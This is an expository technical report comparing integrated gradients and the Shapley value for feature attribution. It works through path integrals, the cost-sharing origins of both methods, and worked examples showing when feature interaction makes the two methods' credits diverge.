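# Integrated gradients and the Shapley value: how a single straight path divides credit between interacting features

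## Attribution, integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, which is that feature's share of the change in the model's output. For a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income, age and existing debt, and the attributions indicate how far each feature moved one applicant's score. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the attributions form a map over the picture.

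Integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value are two methods for computing attributions. IG adds up the model's gradient (its partial derivatives with respect to the features) along the straight line from a reference input to the actual input. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, switches features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averages the effects over every possible order. The two methods can differ only where features interact, so that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Researchers disagree about whether such a difference is an error in IG.

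### The attribution problem

Let $f$ be a model that turns a list of $n$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, into a single number. If the model chooses among many classes, $f$ is the score of one of them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, defines an attribution as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction, relative to a second input $x'$. This second input, called the baseline, represents the absence of the features. The paper justifies the baseline on the grounds that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the situation with one in which that cause is missing. Its baseline is a black image for image networks and, for text networks, an all-zero vector in place of the vectors that represent words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other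 baselines in use, which are the population mean, random draws from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

Attribution divides the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. This difference depends on the baseline $x'$, so attributions are meaningful only relative to that baseline.

A natural first attempt is to multiply each feature's change by the partial derivative at the input. This works for linear functions but can be badly wrong for others. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives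 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual increase.

The same attempt can also assign too little credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative at the input is zero, so the attribution is zero, even though the output has risen by 1 and $x$ is the only variable.

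### Integrated gradients

Both failures have the same source: a derivative at the end of the journey describes the function only near the end. IG uses the derivatives along the whole journey. Its formula for feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is the change in feature $i$ from baseline to input. A feature with the same value in both gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along the straight path from baseline to input, along which all features change together. The partial derivative at each point is the rate at which the output responds to a small change in feature $i$ alone. Integrating from 0 to 1 averages this rate over the path, so an IG attribution is the change in a feature multiplied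 by the model's average sensitivity to that feature along the path.

In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. Its average is one half and the variable moves by 2, so the attribution is 1, the full rise. For the firm's spending, the integrals come to about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, for a total of 86.

For a neural network, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true difference in output, though a strongly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Because the method depends on gradients, it does not apply to models whose output changes in jumps, such as ensembles of decision trees.

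The straight line is one of many possible paths from baseline to input. Any other path along which each feature moves in only one direction would also yield attributions, usually different ones. Methods that integrate gradients along a chosen path are called path methods.

### The Shapley value

In game theory the Shapley value divides the proceeds, or the cost, of a joint undertaking among the players who take part in it. To apply it to a model, one treats the features as players and says what the model's output would be if only some of them took part. A coalition is a set $S$ of features that have their input values while all the other features stay at the baseline. The worth of the coalition, $v(S)$, is simply the model's output on that mixed input:

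$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The empty coalition gives $v(\emptyset) = f(x')$ and the full one gives $v(N) = f(x)$. For the firm above, the coalition that contains only the price has the worth $4 \times 12 \times 1 = 48$: the new price with the old amount and the old exchange rate.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the Shapley value in two equivalent forms. The coalition form is

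$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins a coalition. The sum runs over all coalitions without $i$, and the fraction is the weight of each. With three features, $i$ can join the empty coalition (weight 1/3), either of two coalitions with one member (weight 1/6 each) or the coalition of both others (weight 1/3).

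These weights look arbitrary until one turns to the ordering form. Line up the features in some order and switch them from baseline to input value one after another. Each feature then gets the change in output at the moment of its own switch. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\sigma} \big[v(P_i^{\sigma} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\sigma})\big],$$

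where $P_i^{\sigma}$ is the set of features ahead of $i$ in the order $\sigma$. The members of a coalition $S$ can precede $i$ in $|S|!$ different orders, and the remaining features can follow in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. The weight in the coalition form is therefore the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Neither form contains a derivative, so the calculation works for decision trees as well as for neural networks.

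"Shapley value" here always means this version, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. It excludes the conditional-expectation versions known from the explanation method SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output over data that match the input on the features in $S$.

### A model on which the two methods agree

Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The output goes from 0 to 5, so there are 5 units to divide.

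The partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 2 everywhere, so its average along the straight path is also 2. IG multiplies this average by the change in $x_1$, which is 1, so the attribution is 2. The same steps give $x_2$ an attribution of 3.

For the Shapley value, the four coalitions have worths $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 3$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 5$. If $x_1$ switches first, it adds 2 to the output, and $x_2$ then adds 3. If $x_2$ switches first, it adds 3, and $x_1$ then adds 2. Both orders give the same credit, so their average is 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

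Sun and Sundararajan prove that IG and the Shapley value agree on every additive function, not just linear ones. An additive function has the form $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$, where each piece contains only one feature and may curve in any way. Suppose that a method attributes a sum of functions by adding up the attributions for each, and gives nothing to a feature on which a function does not depend. Then the piece $f_1(x_1)$ can give credit only to $x_1$, which must receive the whole change in that piece, and the same holds for every other piece. IG and the Shapley value both meet these two conditions, so their attributions must be the same.

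### Completeness

In each of these calculations, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property is called completeness, and both methods have it regardless of the particular model.

For IG it follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output on the straight path changes at the rate

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating it term by term gives the IG attributions. The result holds for the usual neural networks, including those with ReLU units, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) give an example where this condition fails in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. IG is undefined for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$, because the straight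 path runs along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist.

In any one order of the features, the output starts at $f(x')$ and ends at $f(x)$, and each step in between belongs to exactly one feature. The steps therefore add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ in every order, and so do the Shapley values, which average each feature's steps over all orders.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of attributions: an attribution of 2 means that the feature contributed 2 units of output, and a negative one means that it lowered the output. Completeness fixes the units but not how many each feature should get. For $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the divisions $(5, 0)$ and $(2.5, 2.5)$ both sum to 5, as $(2, 3)$ does, yet the first ignores $x_2$ and the second ignores the difference between the coefficients. When IG and the Shapley value give different attributions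 for a model, both sets still have the correct total, so checking only the total reveals no problem with either. The check does catch numerical error, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, with more points on the line if the sum is off.

### Origins in cost sharing

Both methods are older than the neural networks they are now used to explain. Game theorists and economists developed them for cost sharing, the problem of dividing a joint bill among the people or departments responsible for it. In cost sharing, completeness is called budget balance, and it means that the shares must add up to the bill.

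Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953, for games with a finite number of players. Martin Shubik brought it to accounting in *Incentives, Decentralized Control, the Assignment of Joint Costs and Internal Pricing* (1962), suggesting that firms could use Shapley's axioms as rules for assigning costs internally. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984), he called the value "the combinatoric version of marginal analysis". Economists usually evaluate a margin at a single point, while the Shapley value evaluates a player's marginal contribution over all combinations of the other players. In the value's original form, each player either takes part or stays out. The Shapley-Shubik rule, which *Monotonic Preference Aggregation Mechanisms* (2014) presents alongside the original, extends the value to participants who can demand any quantity. It is the cost-sharing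 counterpart of what this report calls the Shapley value.

IG comes from a different extension. In *Values of Non-Atomic Games* (1974), a work of pure mathematics, Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) used the value of a non-atomic game to set rates for telephone service that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users pay for. The rates had to be fair and cover all costs. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988), two papers in 1982 then restated the theory in purely economic terms, as a way of setting prices for any differentiable cost function.

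Sun and Sundararajan extended both rules beyond cost sharing in 2011. Their version divides the change in a function between any two points, whereas cost sharing starts from zero demand. It also allows functions that fall as well as rise, so a share can be negative. In 2017, Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan at Google applied the Aumann-Shapley rule to deep networks and called it integrated gradients. They tried it on two image models, two language models and a chemistry model. In one chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in a molecule identical attributions even though their neighbours differed. The team traced this to the architecture, which made atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds contribute identically.

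### Use today

IG is still in regular use, partly because it takes little compute. *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry* (2026), a study of underground mining, chose it over two sampling methods for Shapley values because it needs less computation. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* (2026) gives the same reason for choosing IG over SHAP, and cites completeness as its advantage over plain gradients.

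Counts of IG's actual use are modest and vary by field, although *H-Sets* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, calls it "one of the most widely used feature attribution methods". In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 of 15 experts from industry and academia mentioned SHAP-based methods, 7 mentioned LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, and 6 mentioned gradient-based methods such as IG. Of the 32 studies in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 4 used IG or conventional gradient maps, 2 used SHAP-based methods, and 21 used Grad-CAM or related methods, which highlight image regions from the gradients at a network's intermediate layers.

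## Paths: one diagonal and two routes along the edges

IG adds up gradients along a straight line. Other path methods also add up gradients, but along different paths. Although the formula for the Shapley value contains no gradients, the value is an average of the results along such paths, so we can compare it with IG by comparing the paths they use.

### The formula for an arbitrary path

Let $\gamma(\alpha) = (\gamma_1(\alpha), \dots, \gamma_n(\alpha))$ be the position of all the features at stage $\alpha$ of the route, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature $i$ along this path as

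$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The first factor is the model's sensitivity to feature $i$ at the current point, and the second is the speed at which feature $i$ moves there. Their product is the rate at which the movement of feature $i$ changes the output. On the straight path, each feature $i$ moves at a constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, and taking this constant outside the integral gives the formula for IG.

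Completeness holds on every path, by the same chain-rule argument as for IG. The integral depends only on the route, so changing how fast $\gamma$ travels along it has no effect. Wherever $\gamma_i$ is constant, its derivative is zero, so that stretch of the path adds nothing to the integral for feature $i$, however sensitive the model is to that feature.

### The rectangle

With two features, the baseline $(r_1, r_2)$ and the input $(s_1, s_2)$ are opposite corners of a rectangle. At the corner $(s_1, r_2)$, only feature 1 has changed to its input value, and at $(r_1, s_2)$, only feature 2 has. IG follows the diagonal from $(r_1, r_2)$ to $(s_1, s_2)$. An edge path follows two sides of the rectangle, changing one feature completely before it starts changing the other.

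Suppose that feature 1 moves first. Feature 2 stands still along this edge, so it gets nothing there. Feature 1 gets

$$\int_{r_1}^{s_1} \frac{\partial f(t, r_2)}{\partial x_1}\, dt = f(s_1, r_2) - f(r_1, r_2),$$

because the integral of a slope is the difference in height between the two ends. The whole change in output along an edge therefore goes to the one feature that moves. Any rises and falls in the middle of the edge cancel out, which is why the gradient disappears from the result. On the second edge feature 2 moves alone and gets $f(s_1, s_2) - f(s_1, r_2)$. The route turns sharply at the corner, but this causes no difficulty, since one can integrate over each edge separately and add the results.

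If feature 2 moves first, it gets $f(r_1, s_2) - f(r_1, r_2)$, and feature 1 then gets $f(s_1, s_2) - f(r_1, s_2)$. These are exactly the steps in the two orderings that the Shapley value averages. For feature 1 the average is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s_1, r_2) - f(r_1, r_2)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(s_1, s_2) - f(r_1, s_2)\big],$$

and the formula for feature 2 has the same form. Feng, Zhou and colleagues describe the Shapley value in this way in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022): the credit for a feature is the average of the path integrals along the two edges on which it moves.

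The Shapley value therefore depends only on the model's output at the four corners. IG uses the gradient all along the diagonal, which does not pass through the corners $(s_1, r_2)$ and $(r_1, s_2)$. A change to the model near one of those two corners can therefore alter the Shapley value without affecting IG, and a change in the middle of the rectangle can do the reverse.

The routes also divide credit differently. On the diagonal both features move at once, so at every point IG splits a small change in output between them according to the output's slope with respect to each feature and how fast that feature is moving. On an edge only one feature moves, so it gets all the credit for the change in output. The result then depends on which feature moved first, and the Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over both orders.

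If the exchange rate stays at 1, the firm that buys a good abroad spends the amount times the price. The amount goes from 4 to 5 and the price from 1 to 12, so the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Spending is 4 at the baseline and 60 at the input. It is 5 at the corner where only the amount has changed and 48 at the corner where only the price has. If the amount changes first, it is credited with 1 and the price with 55. If the price changes first, it is credited with 44 and the amount with 12. The Shapley value averages the credits from the two orders, which gives 6.5 to the amount and 49.5 to the price.

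On the diagonal, the slope with respect to the amount is the current price, which averages 6.5 between 1 and 12. The amount changes by 1, so IG gives the amount 6.5. The slope with respect to the price is the current amount, which averages 4.5. The price changes by 11, so IG gives the price 49.5. IG and the Shapley value therefore divide the credit the same way, although their routes share only the two end points.

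The rectangle collapses to a line segment when a feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(1, 0)$. Only $x_2$ changes, so the diagonal and both edge paths are the same segment, and $x_2$ receives the full credit of 1 under both methods.

### A function on which the two methods disagree

The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ returns the smaller of its two inputs. It could describe a process that uses two ingredients in equal amounts and stops when either runs out. Let the baseline be $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, or one unit of the first ingredient and three of the second. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the total credit to divide is 1.

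On the straight path, the position at stage $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first ingredient is scarcer at every point after the start, so the function equals $x_1$ along the whole path. Its slope is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$. IG multiplies each slope by the distance that feature moves, giving $1 \times 1 = 1$ to $x_1$ and $3 \times 0 = 0$ to $x_2$.

On the edge route where $x_1$ moves first, $x_2$ is 0 from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, so the output stays at 0 and $x_1$ gets no credit. From $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, the output rises with $x_2$ until $x_2$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. $x_2$ gets credit for the full rise of 1.

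If $x_2$ moves first, the output stays at 0 from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 3)$, because the first ingredient is missing. It then rises to 1 on the way to $(1, 3)$, and $x_1$ gets the credit for this rise. Each feature gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each.

Other paths divide the credit differently. On the curve $(\alpha, 3\alpha^2)$, the second ingredient is scarcer until $\alpha = 1/3$, where both amounts equal 1/3. Up to that point, output rises by 1/3, and $x_2$ gets the credit. After that, the first ingredient is scarcer, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 2/3.

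| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight path (IG) | 1 | 0 |
| Edge path, $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 |
| Edge path, $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the edge paths (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve $(\alpha, 3\alpha^2)$ | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Every row adds up to 1, as completeness requires.

This example comes from the 2017 paper that introduced IG. IG attributes the entire change to $x_1$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the critical variable, while the Shapley-Shubik rule divides it equally. They do not present this difference as an advantage of IG, and comment that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other."

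Each result reflects something true about the function. If the two ingredients grow in proportion, a little more of the second never increases the output, so IG gives $x_2$ zero credit. Despite this zero, the model still depends on $x_2$, because the output would fall from 1 to 0 with none of the second ingredient. The Shapley value reflects this dependence but not which ingredient is scarce, since it gives 1/2 to each feature at $(1, 3)$, at $(1, 300)$ and at $(3, 1)$.

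IG can also change abruptly between similar inputs. At $(1, 1.1)$ it gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. At $(1, 0.9)$, where the second ingredient is now scarcer, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$. The Shapley value for each feature only falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

### A misprint for the same function

The preprint of *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* shows a much larger disagreement for this function. At the input $(5, 1)$, it gives Shapley values of 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$. These figures conflict with Sundararajan and Najmi's own definition in that paper, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. With a baseline of zero, $x_1$ alone is worth $\min(5, 0) = 0$, $x_2$ alone is worth $\min(0, 1) = 0$, and both together are worth 1. Whichever feature switches second gets the whole unit, so the correct Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, as they were at $(1, 3)$.

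The mistake in the printed figures probably came from dropping absent features from the minimum instead of setting them to zero. The coalition of $x_1$ alone is then worth 5, and the coalition of $x_2$ alone is worth 1, because each minimum is taken over a single number. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 5, and $x_2$ gets $1 - 5 = -4$. If $x_2$ comes first, it gets 1, and $x_1$ gets 0. The averages are 2.5 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$, which match the printed figures.

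The negative sign of −1.5 reveals the error, even though 2.5 and −1.5 add up to the correct total of 1. The minimum never falls when one of its inputs rises, so every step on either edge path is zero or positive, and an average of such steps cannot be negative. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, prove for the Shapley value in general that if a function is non-decreasing from baseline to input, no feature gets a negative attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves list non-negative shares among the conditions that the method satisfies.

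The error exaggerates the difference from IG. At $(5, 1)$ the second ingredient is the scarce one, so IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. These values differ from the printed figures by 2.5 on each feature and have the opposite sign on $x_2$. They differ from the correct figures by only 0.5 on each feature, and the signs do not conflict. The preprint has not been revised since February 2020, so it still contains the wrong figures.

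### The claim that IG takes a shortcut

Some researchers treat the difference in routes as a defect of IG. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023, revised 2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues draw the rectangle with the Shapley value on the edges and IG on the diagonal, and write that IG "takes a shortcut compared to path of Shapley Value". They add that with more than two features, the Shapley value follows many bent routes while IG follows one line, and that "this discrepancy may result in inaccurate attributions of individual features".

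The word "shortcut" fits because the diagonal is shorter than the routes along the edges, and following one path takes less work than following several. By completeness, IG's attributions still add up to the full change in the model's output, so the word is misleading if it implies that IG leaves out part of the total. Any error must be in how IG divides that total among the features.

The paper's Theorem 1 does not settle that question. It compares IG with the Aumann-Shapley value, which averages, over $t$ from 0 to 1, what an infinitesimal player adds to a group containing the same proportion $t$ of every player. The proof adds up these contributions over all players and gets the worth of the full group, $f(x) - f(x')$, then adds up the IG attributions over all features and gets the same total. Any path method would give this total, including the curve that gave 2/3 and 1/3 for the minimum.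 Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit after the proof, where they remark that the goal of attribution is to find the contribution of each individual feature.

A group with the same proportion of every feature is a point on the diagonal, so the Aumann-Shapley value follows the same path as IG. Liu and colleagues call IG an approximation of this value, whereas Sundararajan and Najmi describe IG as an extension of it, just as Baseline Shapley extends the Shapley-Shubik rule. The edges of the rectangle in the drawing represent the Shapley value with whole features switched on and off, which the theorem does not cover.

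For the individual features, Liu and colleagues rely on the drawing and on formulas for the two-feature Shapley value. These show that the routes differ but not that the credit does, and the paper works out no case in which it does. The two methods can give the same credit. For the product $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate 1/2 for each feature by both methods, and the methods also agreed on the firm's spending. They give different credit for the minimum at $(1, 3)$, so the claim that individual credit can differ is correct, provided that the features interact.

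Liu and colleagues also infer from the theorem that IG, started from a coalition $S$ and run to the full input, approximates what a feature adds when it joins $S$, and they build a sampling method on this inference. The theorem does not support it, because agreement on the total does not imply agreement on each feature. For the minimum at $(1, 3)$, let $S$ be the empty coalition. When $x_1$ joins it, the output stays at 0, so $x_1$ adds nothing, but IG from the same starting point attributes 1 to $x_1$. Liu and colleagues later list this approximation as one of two reasons why their method deviates from the Shapley value.

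Calling IG inaccurate also requires a standard of accuracy. Liu and colleagues use the Shapley value, which they describe as "appreciated for its accuracy in determining individual contributions", but they do not argue that its division is the correct one. By their reasoning, IG's division of 1 and 0 for the minimum is an error because it differs from the Shapley value's 1/2 and 1/2. The same reasoning would make the Shapley value wrong if IG were the standard.

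## Interaction: when the choice of path changes the credit

IG and the Shapley value give the same credits for the firm's spending but different credits for the minimum of two ingredients. Whether they agree depends on where the interaction lies in the rectangle between baseline and input, not just on whether the features interact, since they do in both examples.

### Measuring interaction

For a smooth function, Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, expresses interaction through derivatives. The effect of a small change in $x_1$ is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_1$. If this slope varies with $x_2$, its own derivative with respect to $x_2$ is non-zero somewhere. That derivative is the mixed second derivative,

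$$f_{12} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}.$$

It is 0 for $2x_1 + 3x_2$, 1 for $x_1 x_2$ and $2x_2$ for $x_1 x_2^2$.

Friedman rates the interaction in a whole data set by averaging the square of $f_{12}$ over it. The credit for a single prediction depends on the interaction's sign, which squaring removes, and its location, which averaging removes. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the unsquared mixed derivative around one input.

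Integrating $f_{12}$ over the whole rectangle gives a number that depends only on the four corners:

$$J = f(s_1, s_2) - f(s_1, r_2) - f(r_1, s_2) + f(r_1, r_2).$$

The joint effect is the part of the change in output that neither feature produces alone. When the firm's amount and price both change, spending rises by 56. The amount alone would add 1 and the price alone 44, so the joint effect is the remaining 11. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), Friedman and Popescu use a similar comparison to test for interaction. Their statistic is zero when the model's average response to a pair of features is the sum of its average responses to each.

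### Without interaction, every path gives the same credit

If no two features interact, the function is a sum of one-feature functions, $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$. The slope with respect to $x_i$ is then $g_i'(x_i)$, whatever the values of the other features. On any path $\gamma$ from baseline to input, feature $i$ gets

$$\int_0^1 g_i'(\gamma_i(\alpha))\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i).$$

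When the function is a sum of one-feature functions, the credit for feature $i$ depends only on that feature's two end values, not on when or how fast it moves or where the other features are at the time. For $x_1^2 + 5x_2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the diagonal, both edge paths and every curve between them give 1 to $x_1$ and 5 to $x_2$. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, point out that the result does not need derivatives. It also holds when the one-feature functions have jumps, as in a sum of decision trees that each use a single feature.

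Sarpong and Commey list the path as one of five mathematical choices behind an attribution. The choice doesn't change the credit each feature gets from an additive function, but it does when the joint effect $J$ is non-zero. A feature gets $J$ more if it moves second on an edge path than if it moves first, so the two edge paths divide the credit differently.

### The gap formula for two features

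Let $x_1$ run horizontally and $x_2$ vertically, with both increasing from baseline to input. The credit to $x_1$ is $B$ if it moves first, along the bottom edge of the rectangle, $T$ if it moves second, along the top edge, and $\mathrm{IG}_1$ if both features move together along the diagonal. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of $B$ and $T$.

Each of these amounts is the integral of the slope with respect to $x_1$ as $x_1$ goes from $r_1$ to $s_1$. The only difference is the height, meaning the value of $x_2$, at which one reads the slope. Now draw a vertical line through the rectangle. Between the bottom edge and the diagonal, the slope changes by the integral of $f_{12}$ along that stretch of the line. Adding up these changes over all vertical lines gives the integral of $f_{12}$ over the triangle below the diagonal. Call this integral $L$, and call the integral over the triangle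 above the diagonal $U$. Then

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - B = L, \qquad T - \mathrm{IG}_1 = U.$$

Therefore $B = \mathrm{IG}_1 - L$ and $T = \mathrm{IG}_1 + U$, and their average is

$$\phi_1 = \mathrm{IG}_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(U - L).$$

The Shapley credit to $x_1$ minus the IG credit to $x_1$ is half the difference between $U$ and $L$. For $x_2$, the gap has the same size and the opposite sign because both methods distribute the same total.

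Sun and Sundararajan derived the two triangle equations in 2011, for the credit to $x_2$, as a step in a longer proof. They used Stokes' theorem, which converts an integral around a closed curve into an integral over the area inside it. Ward and colleagues at Zest AI applied the theorem to machine-learning explanations in 2020. They showed that the difference in credit between any two paths with the same end points is the integral of the mixed derivatives over a surface between the paths. If those derivatives are zero everywhere, both paths give the same credit.

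The two triangles together make up the rectangle, so $U + L = J$. Both methods credit each feature with the effect it would have alone, starting from the baseline, and then divide the joint effect $J$. The Shapley value gives half of $J$ to each feature, while IG gives $L$ to $x_1$ and $U$ to $x_2$.

IG credits the interaction at each point $(a, b)$ to the feature that reaches its coordinate last on the straight path. If the point is below the diagonal, $x_2$ has already passed $b$ when $x_1$ reaches $a$, so $x_1$ completes the combination and gets the credit. If the point is above the diagonal, $x_2$ reaches $b$ after $x_1$ reaches $a$, so $x_2$ gets the credit. For the minimum at $(1, 3)$, all the interaction lies below the diagonal, so IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the scarcer ingredient.

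### Interaction without a gap

For $f = x_1 x_2$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere and each triangle has area 1/2, so $U = L = 1/2$ and the gap is zero. Direct calculation confirms this. On the diagonal, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = \alpha$, which averages 1/2, and the same holds for $x_2$. On each edge path, the feature that moves second gets all the credit, so averaging the two paths also gives each feature 1/2.

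Interaction is therefore necessary for a gap but not sufficient. The diagonal cuts every rectangle into two triangles of equal area, so a constant mixed derivative, however large, never causes a gap. With the exchange rate fixed, the firm's amount and price have a joint effect of 11, and both methods give each feature 5.5. Adding the features' separate effects, 1 and 44, gives credits of 6.5 and 49.5.

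The choice of path still matters for this function. On the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, $x_1$ gets 1/3 and $x_2$ gets 2/3, while each edge path gives the whole unit of credit to one feature. The agreement holds only between the diagonal and the average of the two edge paths.

### A gap from uneven interaction

Replacing $x_2$ with its square makes the interaction uneven. For $f = x_1 x_2^2$, the mixed derivative $2x_2$ increases with height, so the upper triangle contains more interaction than the lower one. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$,

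$$U = \int_0^1 \int_0^{x_2} 2x_2\, dx_1\, dx_2 = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad L = \int_0^1 \int_0^{x_1} 2x_2\, dx_2\, dx_1 = \frac{1}{3}.$$

According to the formula, the Shapley value for $x_1$ should exceed its IG credit by half of 1/3, or 1/6. On the diagonal, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha^2$, which averages 1/3, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3. These averages are the IG credits. The output is zero at every corner except $(1, 1)$, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each feature, and the gap for $x_1$ is 1/6, as the formula gives.

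IG gives $x_2$ twice as much credit as $x_1$ because the output is twice as sensitive to a percentage change in $x_2$ as to the same change in $x_1$. The Shapley value reflects only that both features must be present for there to be any output.

*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* gives formulas for this function with any baseline and input. Subtracting them shows that the gap for $x_1$ is

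$$\phi_1 - \mathrm{IG}_1 = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(s_1 - r_1)(s_2 - r_2)^2.$$

The gap between IG and the Shapley value depends on how far the features move but not on where they start. From $(10, 10)$ to $(11, 11)$ the gap is still 1/6, but the output rises by 331 instead of 1. IG gives 110.33 and 220.67, and the Shapley value gives 110.5 and 220.5. For the same model, the two methods can therefore differ by a large relative amount when the baseline is distant and by almost nothing when it is nearby.

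Interaction can also be negative. Friedman tests a method for finding interactions by applying it to an artificial function of eight features, which includes the term $4\sin(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$, this term starts and ends at 0. Changing $x_1$ alone would raise it to 4, and changing $x_2$ alone would do nothing, so the interaction effect is −4. The Shapley value gives 2 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, while IG gives about 3.14 and −3.14. Both methods give the same signs and a total of zero, but IG's credits are about 57% larger in magnitude.

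### Products of any number of features

With more than two features, Ward and colleagues prove that the methods agree on every sum of one-feature functions and products of two features. Their proof pairs each order of the features with its reverse, so $x_1$ moves before $x_2$ in one order and after it in the other. Averaged over both orders, the value of $x_2$ when $x_1$ moves is halfway between its baseline and its input, which is also its average on the diagonal.

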